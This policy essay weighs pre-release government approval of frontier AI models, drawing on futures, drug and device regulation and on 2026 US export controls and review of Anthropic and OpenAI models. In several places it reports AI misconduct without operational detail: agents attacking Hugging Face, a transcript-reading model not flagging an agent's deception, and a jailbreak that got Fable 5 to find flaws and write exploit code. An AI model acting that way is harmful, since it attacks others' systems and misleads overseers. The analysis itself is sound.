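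The investigators could not fully explain the behaviour even afterwards. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days without payment, according to beSpacific, which reproduced their account of the terms. OpenAI mostly limited them to one week of activity and did not let them question the unreleased model responsible for most of that activity. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to read the transcripts, although a version of it had taken a small part in the attack. In one case, GPT-5.6 did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. An agency that wanted to learn from such incidents would need much better access, and probably a model from a different developer to help read the transcripts.

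### What tests have caught

Tests have also given developers good reason to be careful. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. According to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, Anthropic held back Mythos in the spring because of its hacking skills, then released Fable 5.2 to all paying customers in November 2026 but kept the less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, for vetted groups.

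Events after Mythos first reached its selected users partly support the test results. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software flaws that July and took it as a sign that AI was finding them in large numbers. If the model had been good only at tests, its users would not have found many flaws in real programs. But more disclosures don't necessarily mean more harm, since most of the people with access were defenders.

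The companies made their 2025 decisions because they could not show that the models were safe, without needing proof that they were dangerous. An approval rule would require developers to show roughly the same thing. A test can show that a model has a capability, such as breaking into programs, if the model does it under fair conditions, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks one. The best evidence is that the model fails badly at the easy steps of a task, even after skilled testers have trained it and given it good tools. Frontier models pass more and more of those steps, so developers will find it harder to provide this evidence with each new model.

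### What a record of forecasts would look like

A regulator could measure how well the tests predict harm by scoring the testers' forecasts. Before each release, the testers would write down the probability that each of several clearly defined events will happen by a certain date. Someone with no stake in the answer would later record what happened. A common way to grade these forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, while one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

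Nobody appears to keep a record that matches forecasts of harm made before a release with what happened afterward, though parts of one exist. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho gave a 10% chance that AI could move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's websites by the end of 2026, and 50% by mid-2028. Forecasts like these are easy to grade, but they are about work rather than harm. Epoch AI also keeps a public database of software vulnerabilities, which records outcomes but not earlier forecasts to compare them with. METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

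Congress could require such logs, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the "kill switch" bill would make developers report only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". A developer could therefore argue that it did not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

Catastrophes are too rare to be used to judge forecasters. If developers release 20 frontier models a year and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the first disaster would take 50 years to arrive on average. Credit ratings were easier to check, because thousands of securities paid or failed to pay within a few years. A useful track record for AI forecasts would have to rely on more common events, such as a serious jailbreak within 90 days of release, a confirmed crime that the model made easier, or the discovery of a dangerous skill that testers had said the model lacked.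 Forecasters who do badly on these events would deserve little trust on disasters either, and even those who do well might be poor at predicting disasters.

A correct warning can also look wrong because the developer acted on it. If testers warn that a model will help criminals and the developer withholds it, the predicted crimes do not happen. Once an open-weight model is as capable as the withheld one, researchers could partly get around this problem by looking for the harm the testers predicted. The comparison would be inexact, because defences may have improved by then. But if several such models were released and the harm never appeared, that would be a good reason to doubt the tests.

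## What approval costs in delay and lost innovation

Even a test that predicts harm well is not worth requiring if people lose more by waiting for the result than they gain from it. Approval has four drawbacks. Firms pay to gather evidence, and the agency pays people to read it. Buyers wait for the product. The agency refuses some products that would have done more good than harm. And some firms never start work on a product because they expect approval to take too long or cost too much.

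Budgets and waiting times are on record, but nobody keeps a list of products that firms never attempted. Researchers have to estimate this lost innovation by comparing a market before and after a rule changed, two places with different rules, or products that a regulator has exempted from approval with similar products that still need it. The reliability of an estimate depends mostly on whether anything else differed between the two sides of the comparison.

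### Futures contracts before and after 2000

Before Congress allowed self-certification in December 2000, a futures exchange needed months, and sometimes more than a year, to write the document justifying a new contract, according to Gorham and Kundu's *A Half-Century of Product Innovation and Competition at U.S. Futures Exchanges*. The CFTC then had up to 12 months to decide whether to approve the contract.

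Gorham and Kundu counted 916 new contracts between 1956 and 2010. Exchanges launched about five a year in the 1950s and 1960s and 65 in 2007, the peak year. Self-certification may not explain much of the rise. Launches had already tripled to about 15 a year in the 1970s, the decade in which the CFTC began approving contracts, and they grew quickly again in the 1990s, when exchanges still needed its approval. In 1998, one New York exchange listed 31 currency contracts.

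Trading also moved from floors to screens, a change the two big Chicago exchanges took seriously from 2003. A new contract then needed only a little server space instead of floor space and people to trade it. Gorham and Kundu consider this the other main reason for the rise after 2000. The two changes came so close together that a count of contracts cannot separate their effects.

The official wait had also become much shorter than 12 months by the time Congress acted. The CFTC reported approving 70 contracts under the fast track it introduced in June 1997, 36 through the 10-day procedure and 34 through the 45-day one, and another 42 by ordinary review. For most contracts, then, ending prior approval saved between ten days and six weeks of waiting for officials. Exchanges may have saved more time by not having to write the long justification.

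The exchanges complained about the review anyway. The chairman of the New York Mercantile Exchange told Congress that it added "cost, uncertainty, and delay" and had little value, if any. The CFTC's *Revised Procedures for Listing New Contracts* (1999) quotes him and also describes a dispute relevant to Posner and Weyl's idea of provisional approval. The CFTC had first proposed to let exchanges list a contract immediately and apply for approval within 45 days. The exchanges objected that people would avoid a contract whose terms officials might still change. The Chicago Board of Trade said this had happened when it marked new terms in its soybean oil contract as "pending Commission approval". The number of outstanding contracts grew more slowly than the Board had expected. The CFTC dropped the later review. The exchange had an interest in less regulation, but its account is plausible. If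 customers hold back until the final decision, provisional approval saves less time than it appears to, and the agency gets less of the sales data it was supposed to learn from.

How much time the SEC's 2025 listing standards save depends on the asset. If a cryptocurrency already qualifies, the exchange avoids the old wait of up to 240 days. If it can qualify only by having a futures contract for six months, and nobody has listed one yet, the exchange must still wait those six months, so it saves about two months at most. In 2019, the SEC made a similar change for ordinary exchange-traded funds, whose sponsors had previously needed individual exemptions.

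### What became of the extra contracts

Most new futures contracts fail. Gorham and Kundu found that more than half of those that exchanges launched by 2006 had no trading in their fifth year. One Chicago exchange listed nine stock index contracts in 2005, and all nine failed by the end of the year. The American arm of the German exchange Eurex launched eight contracts a year, more than any other exchange, and closed after five years.

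The most important contracts came earlier, between 1972 and 1982, when exchanges introduced currency, interest rate and stock index futures. Most of today's heavily traded contracts date from that decade or are variations on ones that do. The CFTC's approval rule was in force for most of that period. By almost every measure in the study, the 1980s were the best decade for launches, although some of those measures favour older contracts, which have had longer to build up trading. Nobody knows what exchanges would have launched without the rule, but it clearly did not prevent them from launching very successful products.

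Trading volume doesn't measure benefit either. By Posner and Weyl's standard, a contract that gamblers trade heavily does more harm than one that nobody trades. A contract that copies another exchange's may look worthless but still help customers. Gorham and Kundu describe ELX, an exchange owned by some of the largest trading firms, which copied established Treasury contracts and gave its owners a way to keep the market leader's fees down.

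The number of new products has become an even less informative measure of innovation since then. The CFTC's list of certified products for April 2024 includes contracts on whether Costco will announce a price increase and whether India will meet its climate goal. Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC 'streamlines' self-certification process amid prediction boom*, reports an "explosion" of self-certifications over the following two years. If each one counted as an innovation, American finance would appear more inventive than ever.

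Delay can also cost a firm money without doing the public much harm. On average, contracts that introduced something new attracted almost three times as much trading over their lifetimes as contracts that copied another exchange's. An exchange that loses its lead during a review may therefore lose a lot of money, but if a rival launches the same contract at the same time, customers are no worse off. The CFTC recognised this problem in 1999 and barred exchanges from self-certifying a copy of a contract that a competitor had submitted for approval.

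### New drugs after 1962

The evidence from medicine is better, because researchers can compare countries and sometimes measure whether a product works. The best-known estimate is in Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962. After Congress required proof that drugs work and removed the FDA's deadline, the average was 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

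To estimate how much of this fall the law had caused, Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962. It explained the number of new drugs each year by how many prescriptions people had been filling, how much they had been spending on doctors, and how many new drugs companies had already introduced. He then used the model to predict how many new drugs would have appeared each year after 1962 without the law. The prediction was about 41, and he attributed the whole difference between that and the actual number to the law.

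This is a lot to conclude from 15 yearly observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and although the model accounts for that fall, a model can fit a short series by luck. The FDA and others argued that chemists were running out of easy discoveries. The comparison with Britain is good evidence against this explanation, because scarcer discoveries should have affected both countries. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. The law probably did reduce the number of new drugs substantially, even if the evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as Peltzman's.

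It is harder to say whether patients lost by it. Peltzman estimated that they did, and that the loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases. He based this on how much of the new drugs people bought, assuming that doctors and patients eventually find out which drugs work. If they don't, his method counts a useless drug that keeps selling as a benefit. He also checked his estimate against expert evaluations of drugs, which also suggested a loss. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, adds that drugs the American Medical Association considered ineffective had a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it. But Peltzman's estimate leaves out safety, including any later disaster the new law may have prevented. He does not credit the new law with keeping thalidomide off the American market, because the FDA had done that under the old one.

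Mulligan looked at the approval of generic drugs, which nobody doubts will work because they copy drugs that patients have taken for years. In 1984 Congress told the FDA to decide on generics within 180 days but set no penalty for lateness, and by 2015 the median wait was 42 months. The delay matters because competition lowers prices. According to FDA figures that Mulligan cites, a generic sells for 6% less than the branded drug when it is the only generic, but for 48% less when there are two.

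In 2017 a new commissioner made competition a priority, and generic drug approvals rose from 54 a month to 73. Over the next two years, retail drug prices fell 1.5% relative to other prices, after rising 3.7% in the previous two. They then fell another 5.1% while approvals slowed to 61 a month. New competitors may take time to affect prices, or something else may have lowered them. The price difference between one competitor and two is stronger evidence for approving generics faster.

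Mulligan argues that during the pandemic, because vaccines had not yet been approved, some people turned to remedies that required no proof of safety or effectiveness. If so, the harm from delay also included any harm those remedies did.

### Paying for information about medical devices

The first company to bring a new kind of medical device to the FDA waits longer for approval than the company that follows. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found a difference of 7.2 months, or 34%, in approvals from 1977 to 2007, which implies a wait of about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for the first follower. She put the cost of the extra months at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, so the FDA may have spent the extra time working out what evidence to ask for. The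 delay gives a company some reason to let a competitor go first. Earlier studies of drugs, by contrast, had found that early applicants got an advantage.

Testing may still be worthwhile despite these drawbacks. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) estimated the costs and benefits of testing stents, which hold open narrowed heart arteries. Between 2004 and 2013, European rules required evidence that a stent was safe, while the FDA also wanted evidence that it worked, usually from a large trial. On average, American doctors had 11 stents to choose from and European doctors had 39. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

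But Europeans knew less about the stents they were using. Companies had published a clinical trial for only 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA had approved, and the American trials were almost five times as large. Grennan and Town looked at how European hospitals used stents that were going through American trials. Use of those stents increased and became steadier over time, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the trials. Use of other stents showed neither change.

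European hospitals learned practically nothing about a stent from using it. Grennan and Town attribute this to the lack of any system in Europe for linking each stent to what happened to the patient. Their finding is a serious problem for Peltzman's assumption that buyers find out for themselves how well a product works, at least for products whose results are hard to see.

They combined these findings in a model of what patients gain from better information and lose from delay and reduced choice. They estimated that patients and companies together would do best if trials lasted at least 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required. The American rules were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy, and Europe could have gained 3 to 7% by requiring more testing. Europeans also benefited from the stricter American rules, and would have been 6.4% worse off if the FDA had asked for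 no more than European regulators did.

In the model, early release combined with monitoring could also do better than either system. It would raise welfare by 15 to 18% if doctors could learn as much after approval as they do from trials, at no extra cost. That is an upper limit, since good monitoring is never free. Early release alone would not achieve this gain, because European hospitals already had early release.

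Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, reached a conclusion much less favourable to the FDA. He compared types of device that the agency had moved into a less strict category with similar types that it had not moved. The strictest category requires clinical trials and costs a company $75 million on average. The middle one requires proof that a device resembles one already on sale, which costs $24 million and takes ten months. When the FDA moved a type of device from the strictest category to the middle one, patenting and applications tripled, and ten times as many new companies entered. Prices for procedures using those devices fell 40% in the hospital system he studied. Some rates of death and serious injury rose, but not significantly.

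Rogers also studied devices that the FDA freed from review altogether. Injury rates for these devices fell, and he thinks the threat of lawsuits explains why. FDA approval protects a manufacturer from many claims, so a company that no longer needs approval has to worry more about being sued. As Shavell's theory predicts, safety improved most at large companies, which cannot escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. Regulators who set up a new approval system should therefore be careful about letting approval protect firms from lawsuits, since protected firms may take less care.

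Rogers and Grennan and Town can both be right, because they studied products at different stages. Grennan and Town studied new stents, which were largely unknown when companies applied to sell them. Rogers studied types of device that the FDA moved to a lighter category after seeing how they had performed, so the agency was presumably choosing ones that looked safe. Strict review seems worthwhile for unfamiliar products and increasingly wasteful as experience builds up. Rogers's results are weak evidence of what would happen if a regulator dropped approval for products it did not yet understand. They do suggest that review burdens newcomers most, because innovation rose most among small companies and those with little experience of the FDA.

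### How long is 30 days for a frontier model?

The United States has never licensed frontier models, so researchers cannot compare American AI development before and after licensing, as Rogers did for devices. The 2026 debate was mostly about how long the government should have access to a model. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reports that a draft executive order in May would have given officials up to 90 days, that some people in the industry wanted 14, and that the order President Trump signed in June allowed up to 30. Senator Warner proposed 45 days for his AI Safety Board.

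Anthropic's releases give some sense of how long these periods are relative to the pace of AI development. The company launched Fable 5 on about 9 June, and the government forced it offline three days later, as the R Street Institute notes. Fable 5.1 came next, then Fable 5.2 in November, so a new version came out roughly every 75 days. Meanwhile, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability.

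| Review period | Share of a 75-day release cycle | Share of a four-month lead over open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 19% | 11% |
| 30 days | 40% | 25% |
| 45 days | 60% | 37% |
| 90 days | 120% | 74% |

Under a 90-day review, a company could still release a model every 75 days by submitting each one while officials were reviewing the last. But each model would reach customers about three months later than it otherwise would, and the agency would sometimes have to test two models from the same company at once. The loss would be larger if developers need to see how customers use one model before finishing the next.

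The delay can be shorter than the official period, because a developer may hand over a model while it is still running its own tests. If those tests would have taken 20 days anyway, a 30-day review adds only ten. The delay can also be longer, because under the June order the government's 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", and the public may have to wait for those partners to finish as well. A deadline also does little to limit the delay if nothing happens when officials miss it, as makers of generic drugs have experienced.

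Economists could use the June shutdown to study what customers lose when a model is delayed. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers can have built much around it, and losing it was much like having it arrive late. Researchers could compare how much work the first customers got done with and without the model. That would be more informative than the developer's lost sales, because most customers can use an older or rival model in the meantime and lose only the difference between the two.

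### When approval is worth its cost

A simple rule puts these costs on the same scale as the harm that approval prevents. Requiring approval is worthwhile on average if:

*h* × *s* × *H* > *b* × *T* + *C* + (1 − *h*) × *f* × *B*

The symbols mean:

- *h*: the share of submitted models that would do serious net harm
- *s*: the share of those harmful models that the agency catches
- *H*: the average harm that a harmful model would do if released
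- *b*: the benefit that users lose for each day a model is late
- *T*: the number of days the review adds
- *C*: the cost of the review to the firm and the agency
- *f*: the share of good models that the agency wrongly refuses
- *B*: the value of a good model that it refuses

Everything on the left is harm that the agency prevents for each model it reviews. Everything on the right is what the review costs.

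The following numbers are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose that 1% of models are harmful and the agency catches half of them. Each day of delay costs users $10 million, the review adds 30 days and costs $10 million, and the agency refuses 5% of good models, each worth $2 billion. Approval then costs an average of $409 million per model reviewed: $300 million for delay, $10 million for the review and $99 million for wrongful refusals. The agency catches a harmful model in one of every 200 reviews, so a harmful model would have to do 200 times $409 million of damage, or about $82 billion, for approval to break even.

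The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Harm at which approval breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | $82 billion |
| The agency catches 10% of harmful models | $409 billion |
| 0.1% of models are harmful | $820 billion |
| 10% of models are harmful | $8 billion |
| The review adds 14 days | $50 billion |
| The review adds 45 days | $112 billion |
| The review adds 90 days | $202 billion |
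| Each day of delay costs $100 million | $622 billion |
| The review costs $20 million | $84 billion |
| The agency refuses 10% of good models | $102 billion |
| Each refused model is worth $20 billion | $260 billion |

The cost of the review hardly matters to the public, although it may decide whether a small company can afford to apply. Cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 matters much more. But whether requiring approval is worthwhile depends most on how common harmful models are, how many of them the agency catches, and how much a day of access is worth. Estimates of each could be wrong by a factor of ten, so two reasonable people can apply the same rule and reach opposite conclusions.

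It is easy to overestimate *s*, because the agency should get credit only for harmful models that would otherwise have been released and done the damage. If it catches half of them, but the developers' own tests would have caught four-fifths of those anyway, the true value of *s* is 10%, and the break-even harm rises to $409 billion. Estimating *s* therefore requires forecasting how much testing firms would do without the rule. *Regulating New Product Testing* (Collard-Wexler, Grennan and Steck, 2024) models innovation, testing and competition to examine this sort of question. The estimate of *s* should be lower still if an open-weight model with the same dangerous skill will soon be available.

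The size of the harm also matters more than the debate in Congress might suggest. In the example, an agency that prevented harms of $1 billion, the damage threshold in two of the bills, would save an average of $5 million per review, at a cost of $409 million. If each harmful model would instead do $1 trillion of damage, the agency would save $5 billion per review. Approval is therefore hard to justify with disasters that only just reach the bills' threshold, unless harmful models are very common.

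The rule leaves out products that firms never attempt, and counting them would make approval look worse. It also leaves out what people learn about the models that pass. European doctors used a stent more as they learned about it from American trials, and a hospital might adopt an AI model sooner if an agency had tested it. The rule also treats a one-in-100 chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion. Someone who gives extra weight to avoiding the largest disasters would accept approval at a lower level of expected harm.

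Officials could lower the break-even harm by reviewing fewer models. Suppose a quick test picks out one model in ten for full review and misses none of the harmful ones. The share of reviewed models that are harmful rises from 1% to 10%, and the break-even harm falls from $82 billion to $8 billion, while the other nine in ten go on sale almost immediately. No real test would be that good, but even a mediocre one could save more than lowering the fee or shortening the wait by a few days. The June order uses a classified test of cyber skills to decide which models it covers. Whether such a test picks out the right models probably matters more than whether officials then get 14 days or 30.

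## Controls on model release in the United States, China and the European Union

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up the classified test and the 30-day review as voluntary. Ten days later his administration used a different law to force two models offline, and by the end of the month it had persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third model. China and the European Union already had written rules. China requires approval before a public launch, while the EU lets developers release a model first but can have it taken off the market.

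### What the June order says

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it a few hours before, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR found few differences between that draft and the order he signed in June, apart from a cut in the review window from 90 days to 30. One of BGR's directors thought companies would still fear that a voluntary system might become compulsory.

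*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models after consulting other officials. A developer may ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, may offer the government early access. Officials and the developer then choose together which trusted partners get the model next.

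The early access is meant to help defenders. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Doing so would partly address the concern that early access benefits only companies with the best security teams.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This limits only what officials may do under section 3, so it is narrower than the ban on licensing it is often described as. Section 5 leaves every department's existing legal powers intact and adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. An official could therefore still block a model under another law, and the developer could not sue for a breach of section 3(c).

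### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, almost two months before the framework was due. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped red-team Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

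Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past those safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the government's reaction to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

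On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

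The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without first giving public notice or inviting comment. Just Security notes that it has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which is why the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

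Nobody had used these rules to control access to an AI model before. A customer who sends a question to Fable gets an answer but never receives the weights, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law might not cover it. A congressional letter of 18 June called the order a significant new use of the power (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July the head of the bureau that administers export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

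### Why the government acted

The government never published a full explanation. The letter cited national security without giving details, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review. Freifeld (2026) reported that the Commerce Department did not answer questions from Reuters about its legal authority.

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest account from the government's side. He said a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) reports his view that the controls were meant to make the company fix the problem and could end quickly if it cooperated.

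But an unnamed official gave Axios a different condition, which Transformer repeats: the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. People outside the government offered other explanations. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman) adds that some people blamed Anthropic for sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, and others blamed its quarrel with the Pentagon.

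Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. A better safeguard would deal with the jailbreak, but it would not help with the government's networks, which needed time, or with a theft, which would need tighter security at Anthropic. A company therefore needs to know why it lost permission in order to work out how to regain it.

Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested, even the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

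Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but other researchers who have the Amazon report could repeat the tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting the company. Anthropic says that government testers at CAISI later examined both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, thought highly of safeguards that another part of the department had treated as an emergency. Strong safeguards can still have one dangerous hole, though, and outsiders cannot rule that out without the government's evidence.

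Hoefer distinguishes two rules the government might have been applying. The first would restrict a model only if it adds substantially to what attackers can already do. Under that rule, Anthropic's comparison, if correct, nearly settles the matter in the company's favour. The second would restrict any model with a dangerous skill, whatever else is available, on the ground that nobody can take a skill back once it has spread. This rule makes the comparison irrelevant, but it would also justify controls on GPT-5.5 and many other models, and the government reportedly planned none. Hoefer thinks officials will tend towards the second rule because it is easier to apply, since they need to test only the model under review.

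### The terms of return

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter but kept the controls on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these organisations were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The less restricted model therefore came back first, for selected users, while the one with stronger safeguards stayed offline because anyone could have used it.

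Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable back the next day, 19 days after losing it. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to "diversion risks", the export-law term for the risk that technology will reach someone who should not have it. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange for the withdrawal, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems itself, tell officials about malicious use, and help write standards for later models.

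Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Customers therefore lost some of the model's usefulness, as well as the 19 days.

Anthropic also made commitments that went well beyond the jailbreak. It promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government testing and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with officials on testing. But early access was the main thing the June order had asked developers to give voluntarily, and Anthropic expanded it while two of its products were under an export ban.

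### How OpenAI's next model was delayed

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the White House asked it to limit the release. Both the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos, according to a source quoted in CNN's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to only about 20 companies, each approved by the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been prepared to release it in stages but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

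OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model had not crossed the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. The model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack unaided. OpenAI conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as a reason for releasing the model in phases. It accepted the government's process as a short-term step but did not want it to become the default.

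CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration and called the administration's technical abilities impressive. This is some evidence that the review improved the model, although Altman had an incentive to praise officials who might review OpenAI's next one.

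A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how to release their models. The official was probably right in law, since OpenAI had received a request, not an order. But two weeks earlier Anthropic had turned down a request and lost both of its newest models within days.

### A secret framework and a public accord

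The administration finished the framework around the start of August, as the June order required. An official confirmed this on 3 August and said the White House would discuss the framework with companies the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House has since said it will keep the framework secret. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that soon after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

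On 29 September, after the summer's hacking incidents, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies each promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the reports. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and keep models from hacking into other systems. The accord is broader than the June order in one respect, because a company can apply such controls to internal use.

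Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it, but the White House announced no means of enforcement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. This shows that developers sometimes hold back without an order, but the accord would not have required OpenAI to do so.

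### Was this a licensing regime?

The Cato Institute and Transformer disagree about much of AI policy, but both described the administration's actions in June as licensing. Cato, which opposes licensing, called this a "licensing system in disguise" and objected to the government's power over releases. Transformer, which thinks truly dangerous models probably do need government oversight, said the administration had in effect established the worst version of a licensing regime, and objected to the lack of any rules for using that power.

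De Mooy suggests asking whether a developer could find out what makes a model subject to review, how long the review can last, who gets access, how to challenge a decision and what the public will learn. The next table applies most of these questions to the American measures.

| Question | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 preview | Framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a public standard? | No | No | No, the test is classified |
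| Was there a deadline? | No | No, it took 13 days | Up to 30 days, but no public rule on what happens then |
| Did officials publish reasons? | Only "national security" | No formal reasons | The order does not require any |
| Could the company appeal? | Courts have very little power to review export controls | There was no formal decision to appeal against | The order creates no enforceable rights |

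Courts have little power over export control decisions because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could still have challenged the order as unconstitutional, but the case would probably have taken much longer than 19 days.

The letter to Anthropic imposed a licence requirement on two named products, but only after they had gone on sale, so it worked as product intervention. The release of GPT-5.6 was closer to pre-market approval, because the public had to wait until officials were satisfied, although no law required this. In both cases the government had the main power of a licensing agency without the duties that usually come with it.

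Some of the secrecy is defensible, because if the NSA published its test, developers could train models to pass it and attackers might learn which methods worry the agency. But De Mooy notes that export rules for encryption have long used public thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing which kinds of capability trigger a review. She would also let a release go ahead when the time for review runs out, unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. This default matters most, for the same reason it did in American drug law.

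Anthropic and its partners have drafted part of a possible standard. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. The government might still have disagreed about the score, but both sides would have been judging the technique by the same criteria.

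### China's filing system

China has required providers to clear generative AI services with the state since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The rules cover services for the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most chatbots. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, providers wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so the process works much like a product licence, although it is not one in law. Companies that use a model only internally do not need to file.

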